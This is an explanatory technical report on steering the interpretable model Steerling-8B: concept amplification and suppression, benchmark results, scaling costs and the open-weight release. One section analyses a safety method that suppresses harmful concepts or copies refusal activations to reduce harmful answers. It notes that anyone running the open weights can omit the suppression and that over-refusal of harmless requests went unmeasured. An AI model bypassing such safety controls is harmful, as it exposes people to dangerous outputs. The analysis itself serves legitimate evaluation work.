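Steering changes what a model writes by strengthening or weakening a concept inside it, without changing the prompt or the weights. For example, when Plant and Guo amplify "Marine Sea Life" in Clarity, the model responds to their question about African fauna with an answer about fish. Researchers have steered ordinary models since at least 2022, and Madsen and colleagues cite such work in their report, although they write that control without prompts is "not possible in other existing models". Steerling-8B differs from ordinary models because it already has a labelled vector for each named concept, so users don't have to construct one.

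### Amplifying a concept

To amplify a concept, the software scales the concept's vector $K_c$ to a length of 1 and adds a multiple of it to the model's internal numbers at every blank position. It repeats this in every layer from a chosen one onward:

$$e_c = \frac{K_c}{\lVert K_c \rVert}, \qquad h_t^{(l)} \leftarrow h_t^{(l)} + \gamma\, e_c \quad \text{for } l \ge L_{\text{inj}}$$

Here $h_t^{(l)}$ is the list of numbers at position $t$ in layer $l$, $L_{\text{inj}}$ is the first layer that receives the vector, and $\gamma$ is the strength.

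A given strength affects some concepts more than others, because some vectors match rows of the output head more closely. Guide Labs therefore sets a target $\tau$ for the largest effect on any token and calculates the strength from it:

$$\gamma = \frac{\tau}{\max_y\, e_c^\top W_y}$$

Suppose one unit of the "coffee" vector raises the logit of "espresso" by 0.5 and every other logit by less. For a target increase of 10, the strength is 10 / 0.5 = 20. A concept whose largest effect is 2 per unit would need a strength of 5.

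The target makes concepts easier to compare, but the logit may not change by that amount. If the software added the vector in four layers and the model passed it on unaltered, the logit of "espresso" would rise by 40. In reality, each later layer transforms what it receives, so steering is less exact than an edit inside the concept layer. However, the later layers can probably fit the concept to the sentence, whereas an edit at the end would promote the same words at every blank.

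An added vector can affect the output even if it doesn't activate the matching concept in the concept layer. The layer's parts always add up to the hidden state, so any change to the hidden state also reaches the output head. If "coffee" stays inactive, the other parts of the sum contain the change. A steered text could therefore be about coffee even though its explanation doesn't list the concept.

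### Suppressing a concept

Suppression has two steps. The software first adds the vector with a negative strength, which pushes the hidden states away from the concept. It then lowers the logits of the tokens that the concept promotes. If $a_c[v] = W_v^\top e_c$ is the concept's effect on token $v$ and $s$ is the strength of suppression, the new logit is

$$\ell_v - s \cdot \text{ReLU}(a_c[v])$$

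The function ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

Madsen and colleagues show why this is necessary with the publishing concept, which promotes "ISBN" and lowers the scores of "problem" and "breakpoints". Suppose its effect is 8 on "ISBN" and −12 on "breakpoints". Plain subtraction with $s = 1$ would lower "ISBN" by 8, as intended, but it would also raise "breakpoints" by 12, which might fill a text about cookery with programming terms. With ReLU, "ISBN" still falls by 8 and "breakpoints" doesn't change.

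However, the first step can cause the same problem, because ReLU prevents it only in the second step. Adding the negative vector to the hidden state also raises the scores of tokens that the concept normally lowers, to the extent that the vector reaches the output head.

The second step also ignores context. The publishing concept promotes "Penguin", presumably because of the publisher, so suppressing it would make the word less likely in a text about Antarctica too. Concepts such as sarcasm have few words of their own, so this step has little to adjust.

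Guide Labs had described a simpler method in February 2026, two days after it released the model. *Steering Interpretable Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) sets a concept's contribution in the concept layer to zero. In its example, a tenant asks how to recover a deposit, and the model suggests a lawyer, mediation or court. The aim is to stop the model from mentioning tenancy law at all. Removing one concept's contribution changes the logits by a known amount, but the earlier layers still process the tenant's question, and other concepts or the residual can still contribute information about tenancy law. This may be why the later method also acts on the earlier layers.

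### The first benchmark

Guide Labs tested amplification on a copy of Steerling-8B from the end of the main training run. For each of 72 randomly chosen concepts, the model continued a fixed prompt for 128 tokens. Mistral, the language model that had also tagged the training text, then gave each continuation two scores from 0 to 2, one for how strongly it expressed the concept and one for how well it read. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the two averages, so a method that forces in the concept but ruins the text scores low.

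| Method | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| Concept's label and description added to the prompt | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| Steering | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |

Steering expressed the concepts more strongly than prompting did, but prompting scored better overall because its text read much better. Steering reduced quality by only 12 percent compared with unsteered text, which was already poor, although Madsen and colleagues blame steering for a substantial loss. Much of the quality gap between steering and prompting arose because prompting improved the text, perhaps because a description gave the model something definite to write about.

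About a third of the concepts, mostly rarer ones, stayed almost inactive in the concept layer at every strength Guide Labs tried. Madsen and colleagues attribute both this and the loss of quality to the absence of added vectors during training. This contradicts Nguyen's earlier claim that adding vectors only at blanks matches the conditions of training, since the training included blanks but no added vectors. Nguyen's other reason for using blanks is more convincing. Fewer positions receive the vector as the model fills in the blanks, so the intervention gradually fades.

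### Training the model to respond

Guide Labs then added steering to the 150-billion-token repair stage. The model had to learn which words should change, and labels for whole chunks were too coarse to teach this, so Guide Labs prepared about 400 million tokens of text with concept labels on individual tokens. In a sentence about a company's shares rising, for example, only the relevant words have the label "Finance".

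During a steering phase, the software adds a concept's vector at blanks where the missing word has that concept's label. Two extra losses then apply. If $I$ is the set of these positions, $k_{c,t}$ is the concept's activation at position $t$, and $T_c$ is a set of words typical of the concept, the losses are

$$L_{\text{respond}} = -\frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{t \in I} \log k_{c,t}, \qquad L_{\text{express}} = -\frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{t \in I} \log \sum_{y \in T_c} p_t(y)$$

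where $p_t(y)$ is the probability of token $y$ at position $t$. The first loss trains the concept layer to activate the concept when its vector is present. The second trains the model to write the concept's typical words, which are those with the highest lift. If these words have a combined probability of 20 percent, the loss is 1.6, and at 80 percent it is 0.2.

The express loss depends only on the combined probability, so a model could satisfy it by repeating one typical word. Guide Labs kept the ordinary prediction loss during these phases so that the text stayed coherent, but switched off the concept, reconstruction and independence losses.

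The respond loss trains the model to activate "Finance" when someone has added the finance vector, even if the visible text has nothing to do with money. High activation after steering therefore shows that this training worked, but it is not independent evidence that the model recognises finance in text.

Four phases, all near the start of the repair, each went through the special dataset once. By the fourth, both losses had stopped improving. The remaining training was ordinary, so that steering would not interfere with the model's other abilities.

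To isolate the effect of the steering phases, Guide Labs ran a 10-billion-token version of the repair with and without them:

| Model, with steering applied | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the main run | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| Short repair without steering phases | 1.208 | 0.989 | 1.088 |
| Short repair with steering phases | 1.244 | 1.139 | 1.189 |
| Full repair with steering phases | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

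The phases raised the harmonic mean from 1.088 to 1.189, almost entirely by improving quality. The concept score had already risen from 1.072 to 1.208 without them, so ordinary training on better text also made the model easier to steer. Scores on five ability tests rose or fell by less than two percentage points. The comparison was fair, but there was only one run of each kind, so we can't tell how much the scores vary by chance.

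After the full repair, the score was 1.148, slightly lower than in the short run. The long period of ordinary training after the last steering phase may have weakened the effect, although the two runs also used different mixtures of text.

Madsen and colleagues give no prompting score for the repaired model. Its steering score is just below the 1.156 that prompting achieved before the repair, and prompting may also have improved, since the model became better at most things. Guide Labs has therefore shown that steering expresses concepts more strongly than prompting, but not that it is better overall. Guide Labs also gives no new figure for the share of concepts that stay inactive.

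The harmonic mean in these tables can look good even if no text scores well on both concept and quality. Suppose half the texts score 2 for concept and 0 for quality, and the other half the reverse. Both averages are 1, so the harmonic mean is 1, although every text scored 0 on one measure. So Guide Labs also calculated the harmonic mean for each text and averaged the results. This stricter score rose from 0.843 after the main run to 0.963 after the repair.

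Guide Labs left the two steering losses out of the instruction training for the version Clarity uses, and Madsen and colleagues report no steering score for it. The fish example shows that this version can still respond to steering, but not how often.

### Combining concepts

Users can also steer towards several concepts at once. The software adds up their vectors, scales the sum to a length of 1 and uses it like the vector of a single concept. Longer vectors count for more because only the sum is scaled. For example, if the vector for "medicine" is (3, 0) and the one for "law" is (0, 1), the combined direction is about (0.95, 0.32), with three times as much medicine as law.

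Nguyen calls this "concept algebra" and suggests a health assistant that gives medical guidance while considering the law. Adding concept vectors doesn't guarantee that the text will combine the ideas sensibly. It might discuss medicine and law in alternate sentences, or drop one of them. In an ordinary model, Hewitt trained pairs of patterns that fail when combined, so combinations need their own tests.

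Nguyen measured steering only with single concepts. He tested 100 concepts with 20 prompts each, producing 2,000 texts. Steering raised the concept score from 0.015 to 0.783 and lowered the quality score from 1.633 to 1.371. The harmonic mean of the steered scores was 0.997. He describes both steered scores as high, but 0.783 is well under half of the maximum. The concepts came through less strongly than in the later benchmark, but the text read better. Differences in the prompts, concepts or steering strength could have contributed.

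His demonstrations use the opening "Things to know before you start", which the unsteered model continues with advice on installing computer games. Guide Labs says it can steer this prompt towards topics including tenancy law, coffee, data visualisation and engine mechanics. An opening this vague is easy to steer. A harder test would give the model a specific question and check whether the steered reply still answers it.

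### Steering ordinary models

To steer an ordinary model, researchers first have to find a suitable vector. One method compares the model's internal numbers on texts with and without a concept. If these numbers average (3, 1) on texts about finance and (1, 1) on other texts, the finance vector is the difference, (2, 0). Another method uses a feature from a sparse autoencoder. In a demonstration by Ramp Labs, the research group of a company that sells expense-management software, a model steered towards expense management answers a question about changes in temperature by comparing them to reimbursement cycles.

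Madsen and colleagues argue that such vectors are only estimates, while Steerling-8B's are parameters that the model itself uses. That makes Steerling-8B's vectors easier to find and name, but not necessarily better for steering. A third of its concepts stayed inactive until at least the end of the main run. Sun and colleagues' converted Llama models also had built-in concept neurons, but steered poorly without adversarial training. Guide Labs compared its vectors only with prompting, so it is unknown whether they work better than vectors fitted to an ordinary model or to Steerling-8B itself.

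The usual benchmark for such comparisons is *AxBench* (2025) by Wu and colleagues. It gives models instructions and rates how well each response expresses the concept, how well it follows the instruction and how fluent it is. It then combines the three ratings into a harmonic mean from 0 to 2. *AxBench* found that even simple methods steer better than sparse autoencoders. In *CLaS-Bench* (2026), prompting generally did better than all the other methods.

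Guide Labs based its own benchmark on AxBench but left out the rating for following the instruction. An answer about reimbursement cycles to a question about the weather would lose points on AxBench for being irrelevant, but could get full marks in Guide Labs' version. Steerling-8B's score of 1.148 is therefore not comparable with AxBench scores.

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) improved on the 2025 results by using labelled examples to choose and label autoencoder features. These features came close to the benchmark's results for LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training a small number of added weights. Part of the earlier failure therefore came from poorly chosen or poorly labelled features. Steerling-8B doesn't have this problem in the same form because its labels come before its vectors.

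*Steer Like the LLM* (2026) describes a method that learns to imitate how a prompt changes a model's internal numbers. It beat prompting and LoRA on two parts of AxBench, which use Google's Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. It won by expressing the concepts more strongly, but the smaller model's answers became noticeably less relevant. In other tests, models followed instructions more accurately with prompting and steering combined than with prompting alone, though some wrote less coherently. Guide Labs hasn't reported results for this combination, which would be easy to try in Steerling-8B.

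Some concepts are also much harder to steer towards than others. *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026) steers models towards six kinds of learning task, from remembering facts to creating something new. Its method scored 1.399 for evaluation tasks, but no method in the comparison reached 0.51 for remembering, which required the model to stop elaborating. A score for each of Guide Labs' 72 concepts would show whether some of them are also much harder to steer towards.

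*How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) points out two flaws in AxBench. Its concepts come from autoencoder features, which are often very narrow, and its prompts were not designed to test particular concepts. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026) is a more practical benchmark that tests whether a method with one fixed setting can control the output, preserve the model's other abilities and keep working under difficult conditions. Steerling-8B's calibration formula would suit this test because it sets the strength for every concept from a single target.

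### Finding and suppressing harmful concepts

Plant and Guo concede that a user can often get the effect of amplification by changing the prompt. They see more value in suppression, because a prompt that forbids something is less reliable. But all of Guide Labs' benchmark scores are for amplification, so the evidence is weakest for the use the company considers most valuable.

To illustrate suppression, Plant and Guo ask Clarity to describe a computer scientist. Its first answer describes a man. After they suppress the concept "Person-Role Nouns", the answer is gender-neutral, and they conclude that people can have more confidence in the chatbot's ability to support hiring. That conclusion goes too far, because suppressing a group of nouns may remove the words that reveal a bias but leave the bias in place. To find out, they would have to compare the model's decisions on job applications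 that differ only in the applicant's gender.

The largest test of suppression is in a March 2026 post by Guide Labs about harmful requests. The procedure starts with an audit, which lists the concepts behind a harmful answer and finds similar training texts. The operator then has two ways to intervene:

- **Suppress the harmful concepts.** The software weakens the concepts that were active in the harmful answer.
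- **Copy a refusal.** The software records the concept activations for "I cannot help with that" and uses them to replace the activations for the harmful request.

The test used requests from the public WildGuard dataset, in categories such as weapons, self-harm and manipulation. The base model gave harmful answers to 80 percent of them. With concept control, the share fell to 29 percent, lower than for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned on 10,000 corrective examples. Guide Labs doesn't say how many requests it used. It attributes the 29 percent to the two interventions together in the text of its post, but to each of them in a caption.

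The fall from 80 to 29 percent is substantial, but the model still answered more than one in four requests harmfully. The comparison with Llama is also between two different base models, and the post gives no figure for Llama before fine-tuning, so the better result may reflect the models as well as the methods. To compare the methods fairly, Guide Labs would have to fine-tune Steerling-8B on the same 10,000 examples.

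The post also doesn't report how the model handled harmless requests. A model that refuses everything would score zero on this test and be useless. This is a serious concern with topic concepts because harmful and helpful texts often share a topic. Suppressing a concept for explosives could block instructions for making them, but also answers about how to store fireworks safely. Someone would have to decide when to apply the suppression, and anyone running the open weights can leave it out.

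Copying a refusal makes little use of interpretability. The software transfers a set of activations regardless of what they mean, so the method could work even if every label were wrong. Suppression is a better test of the labels because the operator chooses which concepts to weaken. Without separate results for the two interventions, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from weakening the chosen concepts and how much from copying a refusal.

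## What the design costs in ability and how it scales

On standard tests, Steerling-8B does worse than most of the open models of similar size that Guide Labs compares it with. The concept layer may not be the reason, because those models had more training and learned from different text. Measuring the layer's effect on ability requires pairs of models that differ only in whether they have it. Guide Labs trained such pairs at small sizes, but it has no 8-billion-parameter model without the layer.

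### How Steerling-8B compares with other models

Madsen and colleagues compare Steerling-8B, before its instruction training, with six open models that have 7 or 8 billion parameters. The scores are percentages. PIQA tests common sense about physical tasks, and Math has harder problems than GSM8K.

| Measure | Steerling-8B | Llama 2 7B | DeepSeek 7B | LLaDA 8B | OLMo 2 7B | Gemma 1 7B | Llama 3 8B |
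|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute relative to Steerling-8B | 1× | 2× | 2× | 2× | 4× | 5× | 16× |
| HellaSwag | 70.3 | 76.0 | 75.4 | 70.5 | 83.8 | 81.2 | 79.1 |
| WinoGrande | 64.2 | 72.5 | 70.5 | 74.8 | 77.2 | 72.3 | 77.3 |
| PIQA | 75.9 | 79.1 | 79.2 | 73.6 | 80.1 | 81.2 | 80.6 |
| MMLU | 46.4 | 45.9 | 48.2 | 65.9 | 63.7 | 64.3 | 65.4 |
| ARC-Challenge | 52.3 | 46.3 | 48.1 | 45.9 | 79.8 | 53.2 | 53.1 |
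| GSM8K | 44.4 | 13.1 | 17.4 | 70.3 | 67.5 | 46.4 | 48.7 |
| Math | 8.0 | 4.3 | 6.0 | 31.4 | 19.1 | 24.3 | 16.0 |
| Average | 51.6 | 48.2 | 49.3 | 61.8 | 67.3 | 60.4 | 60.0 |

Steerling-8B's average score is 6.2 points, or about 11 percent, below the six other models' average of 57.8. The gap is much larger on MMLU, which uses exam questions. Guessing would score 25 percent on that test, so Steerling-8B's 46.4 is only about half as far above chance as Llama 3 8B's 65.4. Steerling-8B has the lowest score of all seven models on HellaSwag and WinoGrande.

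When it released the model, Guide Labs stressed that Steerling-8B beats Llama 2 7B and DeepSeek 7B on average with less compute. This lead comes entirely from GSM8K. On the other six tests, Steerling-8B averages 52.9, Llama 2 54.0 and DeepSeek 54.6. Steerling-8B scored 14.0 on GSM8K before Guide Labs added more mathematics in the repair stage, so the lead probably comes more from the choice of training text than from the architecture.

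Madsen and colleagues also write that Steerling-8B outperforms models trained at comparable budgets. That is true of Llama 2 and DeepSeek but not of LLaDA, which used about the same compute as those two and scores ten points higher than Steerling-8B. LLaDA is also a diffusion model, so generating text by filling in blanks doesn't by itself explain Steerling-8B's low scores.

More compute would probably close part of the gap. Ismail and Adebayo estimated that ten times as much compute cuts a causal diffusion model's error rate by about 15 percent. If that held here, Steerling-8B would match Llama 3 8B's average of about 60 with 16 times the compute. With twice the compute, it would average about 54, far below LLaDA. These figures are rough because the estimate comes from smaller models and five benchmarks.

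Most of the other models' scores come from reports by their own developers, who may have tested them differently. OLMo 2 scores 79.8 on ARC-Challenge while the other models score between 46 and 53, probably because its developers posed the questions differently. The comparison is also dated, since the six models appeared between 2023 and early 2025. Madsen and colleagues left out OLMo 3, the successor to OLMo 2, although they cite the report on it and used its conversation data for Steerling-8B's instruction training.

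After instruction training, Steerling-8B falls further behind. It averages 33.6 on six tests, 26 percent below the average of 45.4 for five of the same models. Before instruction training, it was 10 percent below those five. Some of the new tests are harder, which may have widened the gap. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, Steerling-8B scores 29.5 percent, not much better than the 25 percent expected from guessing.

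### Training models with and without the layer

To measure how much the concept layer itself reduces a model's ability, Madsen and colleagues trained four families of models on the same web text with the same optimiser settings. One family is autoregressive, one uses causal diffusion, and the other two add the concept layer to these designs. They then measured how well each model predicted text it had not seen.

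Each family has four compute budgets, counted in arithmetic operations. A developer can spend a budget on a large model that sees little text or a small one that sees a lot. If $P$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens, the compute is roughly

$$C \approx 6PD$$

With $10^{20}$ operations, for example, a model with 400 million parameters can train on about 42 billion tokens, and one with 800 million on about 21 billion. A model that is too small can't learn enough from its text, while one that is too large runs out of compute before it has seen enough. The team therefore trained four to six sizes per budget and fitted a curve to their losses:

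$$L = a\,(\log P - \log P^*)^2 + L^*$$

The lowest point of the curve gives the best size for that budget, $P^*$, and the loss that a model of this size should reach, $L^*$. Two more formulas describe how these values change with compute:

$$P^* = a_P\, C^{\alpha_P}, \qquad L^* = a_L\, C^{\alpha_L}$$

If $\alpha_P$ is 0.5, a hundred times as much compute calls for a model ten times as large. A more negative $\alpha_L$ means that the loss falls faster. These are the results in the June version of the report by Madsen and colleagues, with 90 percent confidence intervals in brackets:

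| Family | Size exponent $\alpha_P$ | Loss exponent $\alpha_L$ |
|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | 0.528 (0.503 to 0.551) | −0.060 (−0.062 to −0.058) |
| Autoregressive with concepts | 0.621 (0.571 to 0.707) | −0.070 (−0.072 to −0.067) |
| Causal diffusion | 0.632 (0.541 to 0.707) | −0.053 (−0.057 to −0.049) |
| Causal diffusion with concepts | 0.503 (0.442 to 0.598) | −0.072 (−0.074 to −0.070) |

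Each exponent rests on only four points, one per budget.

### Why the layer dominates small models

All the models with concepts use the same list of 33,732 named concepts and 101,196 discovered ones, whatever their size. For each named concept, the layer needs one list of numbers to detect it and another for its vector. Both are as long as the hidden state. Each discovered concept needs 256 numbers for detection and 256 mixing weights. If the hidden state has $d$ numbers, the layer's parameters therefore come to about

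$$2 \times 33{,}732 \times d + 2 \times 101{,}196 \times 256 \approx 67{,}464\,d + 51.8 \text{ million}$$

The smallest test model has a hidden state of 320 numbers, so its concept layer has about 73 million parameters. Not counting the token vectors, the rest of the model has only 9.2 million, so the layer makes up 89 percent of the total. Steerling-8B has a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, and its concept layer has about 330 million parameters, or 4 percent of the total.

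The share falls because the layer grows in proportion to the length of the hidden state, while the backbone grows with the square of that length and also gains layers. Madsen and colleagues expect the layer to make up less than 1 percent of the largest models. This assumes a fixed concept list, but they also hope to reach millions of concepts. With a million named concepts at Steerling-8B's width, the layer would need over 8 billion parameters, as many as the whole model has now. Factorised vectors would reduce this number, but they also reduced coverage in the discovered concepts.

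The compute budgets exclude labelling the text. A model uses about two operations per parameter to read a token, so running the 0.6-billion-parameter annotator over 1.5 trillion tokens would take about $1.8 \times 10^{21}$ operations, or around 2 percent of the $7.6 \times 10^{22}$ used to train Steerling-8B.

### Whether the cost is small and fixed

Madsen and colleagues conclude that the layer causes "a small, fixed scaling offset rather than a growing penalty". A fixed offset would make every model with the layer worse by the same proportion. It would change the multiplier $a_L$ but not the exponent $\alpha_L$, so the lines for models with and without the layer would be parallel on a graph with logarithmic axes. In its summary of the June report, Guide Labs says the lines have "the same slope".

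The exponents in the report imply that the gap in loss between models with and without concepts narrows as compute grows, which looks even better for the concept layer than a fixed gap would. For each tenfold increase in compute, the loss falls by 13 percent in the ordinary autoregressive models and by 15 percent in those with concepts. In the diffusion models, it falls by 11 percent without concepts and 15 percent with them. The intervals don't overlap in either pair.

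Madsen and colleagues attribute the faster improvement mostly to the fixed concept list. The concept layer takes up most of the parameters in the smallest models, which makes them perform unusually badly. Its share shrinks as models grow, and this accounts for some of the improvement with scale. The team used higher budgets for the models with concepts, which reduced the distortion but didn't remove it. They could have removed it by repeating the experiment with shorter concept lists for smaller models.

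The same distortion may explain why Madsen and colleagues got implausible estimates of the loss each model family would approach with unlimited compute. The estimates were 1.86 for ordinary autoregressive models and 1.19 for those with concepts. For diffusion models, they were 2.66 without concepts and 1.94 with them. If these estimates were right, a large enough model would predict text much better with a concept layer than without one, even though the layer and its extra losses only add constraints. The measured range is evidently too narrow to determine these limits.

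The layer also changed how quickly the best model size grows with compute, speeding it up for autoregressive models and slowing it down for diffusion models. With a hundred times as much compute, the best autoregressive model becomes about 11 times as large without concepts and 17 times as large with them. The best diffusion model becomes 18 times as large without concepts and 10 times as large with them. Because the layer changes the exponent, its effect on the best model size grows with compute.

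It's unclear how much weight to give the change in the diffusion models. The two intervals overlap, and the June report gives inconsistent values for the exponent. In an appendix, the text describes it rising from 0.574 to 0.686 in the last phase of training, but the table below shows it falling to 0.503. If 0.686 were correct, the layer would raise the exponent in both designs. Different teams have also found values between 0.514 and 0.634 for ordinary masked diffusion models, so the method itself seems to allow a lot of variation.

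The loss exponents of diffusion models also depend on how researchers measure the loss. More compute helps more when less of the text is blank, because the model has more context to work with. For ordinary diffusion models, the exponent ranges from −0.120 with 10 percent blanks to −0.013 with 90 percent. Madsen and colleagues used the same measure for models with and without concepts, so that comparison is fair, but the diffusion and autoregressive losses aren't directly comparable.

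The largest compute budget in the experiment is 17 times the smallest for ordinary models and 31 times the smallest for models with concepts, although Madsen and colleagues describe the range as three orders of magnitude, or a factor of 1,000. Steerling-8B used about 250 times as much compute as the largest budget for models with concepts, and about 760 times as much as the largest for ordinary models.

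Within that range, the results are evidence against a penalty that grows quickly, but they don't show how large the penalty is for Steerling-8B. The report graphs the gaps between the families but doesn't give figures, and it gives no forecast for an 8-billion-parameter model without the layer. Removing the layer from the finished model wouldn't measure the penalty, because the layer's parts add up to the original hidden state. Any lasting penalty comes from what the backbone learned while training with the layer. The direct test would be to train the same backbone on the same text without the layer, which would take about as many processor-hours as Steerling-8B's main run, which used 161,000.

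In December 2025, Ismail and colleagues called interpretability a "fixed tax", based on pairs of models in three sizes. Average accuracy on five tests was nearly the same with and without the concept layer, especially in the larger models. Accuracy is more direct evidence of ability than loss is, but this result is hard to reconcile with Guide Labs' later tests. The layer that Ismail and colleagues describe had no residual, and in the later tests a 1.5-billion-parameter model did clearly worse without one. If both results held, a model with a concept layer and a residual should be clearly better than one with no concept layer, which nobody has reported.

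### Forecasting Steerling-8B's loss

Madsen and colleagues also used the small diffusion models with concepts to predict how well Steerling-8B would do. Their formula treats model size and training text separately:

$$L(P, D) = L_\infty + \frac{A_P}{P^\alpha} + \frac{A_D}{D^\beta}$$

Here $L_\infty$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited model size and training text, and the other two terms shrink as the model and its training text grow. The formula predicted a loss of 2.61, and a simpler formula without $L_\infty$ predicted 2.25. The measured loss was 2.72.

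The difference of 0.11 means that Steerling-8B typically gave the correct token about 10 percent less probability than predicted. Making up for this would take roughly twice the compute, based on how fast the loss falls in the two diffusion families. The forecast is still good for a model so much larger than the ones used to make it. Some of the error may come from training, since Steerling-8B was trained on a different mixture of text and with too many blanks for much of its main run.

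But the prediction depends heavily on $L_\infty$, which the results from small models barely constrain. In the August version of the report, the 90 percent interval for $L_\infty$ runs from 0.14 to 2.47. The forecast is evidence that developers can plan a model with a concept layer in advance. It doesn't measure how much the layer reduces the model's ability, because there is no corresponding forecast for a model without it.

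Loss is also an imperfect guide to ability. In the second half of Steerling-8B's main run, the loss on unseen text levelled off while the MMLU score fell. Even if the layer had little effect on the loss, it could affect some abilities more than others.

### Whether larger models are more interpretable

Guide Labs found that larger models were easier to understand on its own measures, even though they can store more patterns and have more ways to bypass the concepts. In both designs, models with more compute detected the named concepts better, separated them more clearly from the discovered ones, drew more of each prediction from concepts, and promoted words that better fitted the labels.

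The trends are real but noisy. Curves based on compute alone account for between 49 and 75 percent of the variation between models (50 to 73 percent in the June version). One reason is that such a curve gives every model with the same budget the same value, although some are large and saw little text and others are small and saw a lot. In August, Madsen and colleagues fitted a second set of curves with separate terms for size and text, which account for 62 to 94 percent. They used both sets to predict Steerling-8B's scores:

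| Measure | Predicted from compute | Predicted from size and text | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss (lower is better) | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss (lower is better) | 2.16 | 0.62 | 1.55 |
| Coverage | 0.915 | 0.844 | 0.876 |
| Label alignment (1 to 5) | 3.87 | 3.97 | 3.77 |

The predictions for coverage and label alignment were fairly close, though measured label alignment was below both predictions. Guide Labs writes that the independence loss was better than predicted, but this is true only of the prediction from compute. The curve with separate terms fits the small diffusion models much better, and the measured loss is about two and a half times what that curve predicts. So Steerling-8B's named and discovered concepts overlap considerably more than its size and training text would suggest, probably because of the problems late in its main run.

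The concept loss is the least informative of the four. Guide Labs' published fitted surface gives a loss of 0.0023 for a model with 1.2 billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens, compared with 0.002 for Steerling-8B. Both are close to the 0.0027 that a model could score without using the text. Ismail and colleagues measured detection by AUC instead and found that it stayed flat as models grew. They also found that the separation improved, as in the later experiment.

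Concepts may separate better in larger models partly because the concept list stays the same length. In the smallest model, 33,732 named concepts share a hidden state of 320 numbers, or about 105 concepts per number, compared with about eight per number in Steerling-8B. Guide Labs suggests that larger models have more room to keep concepts apart. If developers lengthened the list as their models grew, concepts might become crowded again, and the experiment can't show whether separation would still improve.

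All four measures describe only the concept layer. The smallest test model has 6 layers before that layer and Steerling-8B has 32, so the amount of computation the concepts don't explain grows with the model. A larger model can do better on every measure and still be harder to understand as a whole.

Training the same model for longer doesn't reliably help, either. During Steerling-8B's main run, the concept loss fell early and then rose slowly, and label alignment and separation also got worse. The training schedules changed over the run, so this doesn't disprove the trend across models, but it suggests that details of training can outweigh the benefits of scale.

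Developers also have to decide which measure matters most, because detection and separation depend mainly on model size, label alignment depends mainly on the amount of training text, and coverage depends on both. The balance of model size and text that gives the lowest prediction loss is therefore a compromise between these measures. Someone who needs labels that fit the concepts' words might train a smaller model on more text and accept somewhat worse separation and prediction.

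## What the open weights let others inspect and change

Anyone who downloads Steerling-8B's weights can read every concept vector, permanently alter the model and run it locally on private text. They can't repeat Guide Labs' training or trace an output to training texts without rebuilding files that the company has not released.

### What is public

| Item | Released? | Terms or substitute |
|---|---|---|
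| Weights of the base model | Yes | Research and evaluation |
| Weights of the instruction-tuned model | Unclear | Clarity runs this version, by invitation |
| Code for running the model | Yes | Apache 2.0 |
| Code for training or fine-tuning | No | None |
| List of concept labels | Announced as a file with the weights | Later instructions omit it |
| Atlas annotator | Not part of the release | None |
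| Labelled training corpus | Not part of the release | The FineWeb Concept Atlas, which has a different concept list |
| Index of training texts | No | Promised for a later release |

Apache 2.0 lets anyone use and change the code, even commercially. The weights have tighter terms because some of the training data was written by other companies' models, which have their own licences. Guide Labs was still reviewing the consequences in June 2026. The company's first software page listed "Apache 2.0" among the model's details, so a business could easily think the licence covers the weights.

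Madsen and colleagues credit two members of the team with releasing both a base and an instruction-tuned model. But in June, Guide Labs' code page still had a "stay tuned" notice for the instruction-tuned version. The base model continues text and isn't trained to answer questions.

It is also unclear whether the concept labels are available. Guide Labs first wrote that the weights come with a file matching each concept number to a description. A week after the release, *Can You See What's Inside?* (Morishige, 2026) reported that there was no official way to look up a concept by name. By June, Guide Labs had replaced its reference to the file with a promise of a walkthrough. Early users may have overlooked the file.

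The model needs about 18 GB of graphics memory, so it runs on a single high-end consumer card such as the RTX 4090, but it generates text slowly. On a DGX Spark, a small desktop computer for AI work, Morishige measured 3 tokens per second for a 50-token text and 1.5 for a 154-token one. This may be partly because the released software's generation loop runs the whole text through the model again at every step, without the caching that causal diffusion was designed to allow. The code of *Steerling-8B Demo*, a public web page by the developer sergidev, contains a copy of this loop.

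Sun and colleagues published the training code for their CB-LLMs, so other researchers can build a new one with different concepts.

### Reading the concepts

Morishige applied vocabulary projection to all the named concepts to find out what they mean. This produced about 3.4 billion scores. Searching the top tokens for "humor" turned up concept 30793, which promotes "jokes", "humor" and "satire", and searching for "python" turned up concept 22657, which promotes "def", "Python" and "tuples". The method partly substitutes for a missing label file, but not for concepts such as sarcasm.

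Anyone with the weights can also measure how strongly each concept activates on any text. In "Python is a popular programming language", a concept that promotes "popular" and "famous" had an activation of 0.98 at the word "popular". At "Python", the strongest concept had an activation of 0.75 and promoted "TypeInfo" and "typeName", names from computer code. Morishige sees these activations as a glimpse of how the model thinks.

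The test setup may instead explain the result, because the sentence contained no blanks. According to the August version of the technical report, the concept loss applies only to blanked tokens, so training never directly taught the model which concepts to activate at visible words. Blanking one word at a time and reading the activations at the blank would match the training better.

Morishige also found that named concepts made up only 7 to 18 percent of the total contribution at each token, with discovered concepts supplying most of the rest. Guide Labs' coverage score doesn't show this split. Morishige measured only one short sentence, which is weak evidence about the whole model, and doesn't give the formula behind the percentages. But anyone with the weights can repeat the measurement on thousands of texts, and Guide Labs provides example code that splits each token's logit into its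 three parts.

A hosted service such as Clarity shows only what its operator chooses to display, and the operator can replace the model at any time. Researchers who download the weights can check each other's results on the same model and keep their texts on their own computers.

The released software can also steer the model. Morishige gave the model the opening "When renting an apartment, the most important thing to consider is", and without steering it continued with advice about location and schools. With the concept "Tenant-landlord Legal Relations" at a weight of 2, it wrote about unpaid rent and eviction instead. At weights of 3 or more, the output became repeated tokens. An activation normally lies between 0 and 1, so if the weight replaces the activation, even a weight of 2 is outside the training range. Madsen and colleagues' later method calibrates the strength for each concept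 instead of relying on a single raw weight.

### Removing a concept permanently

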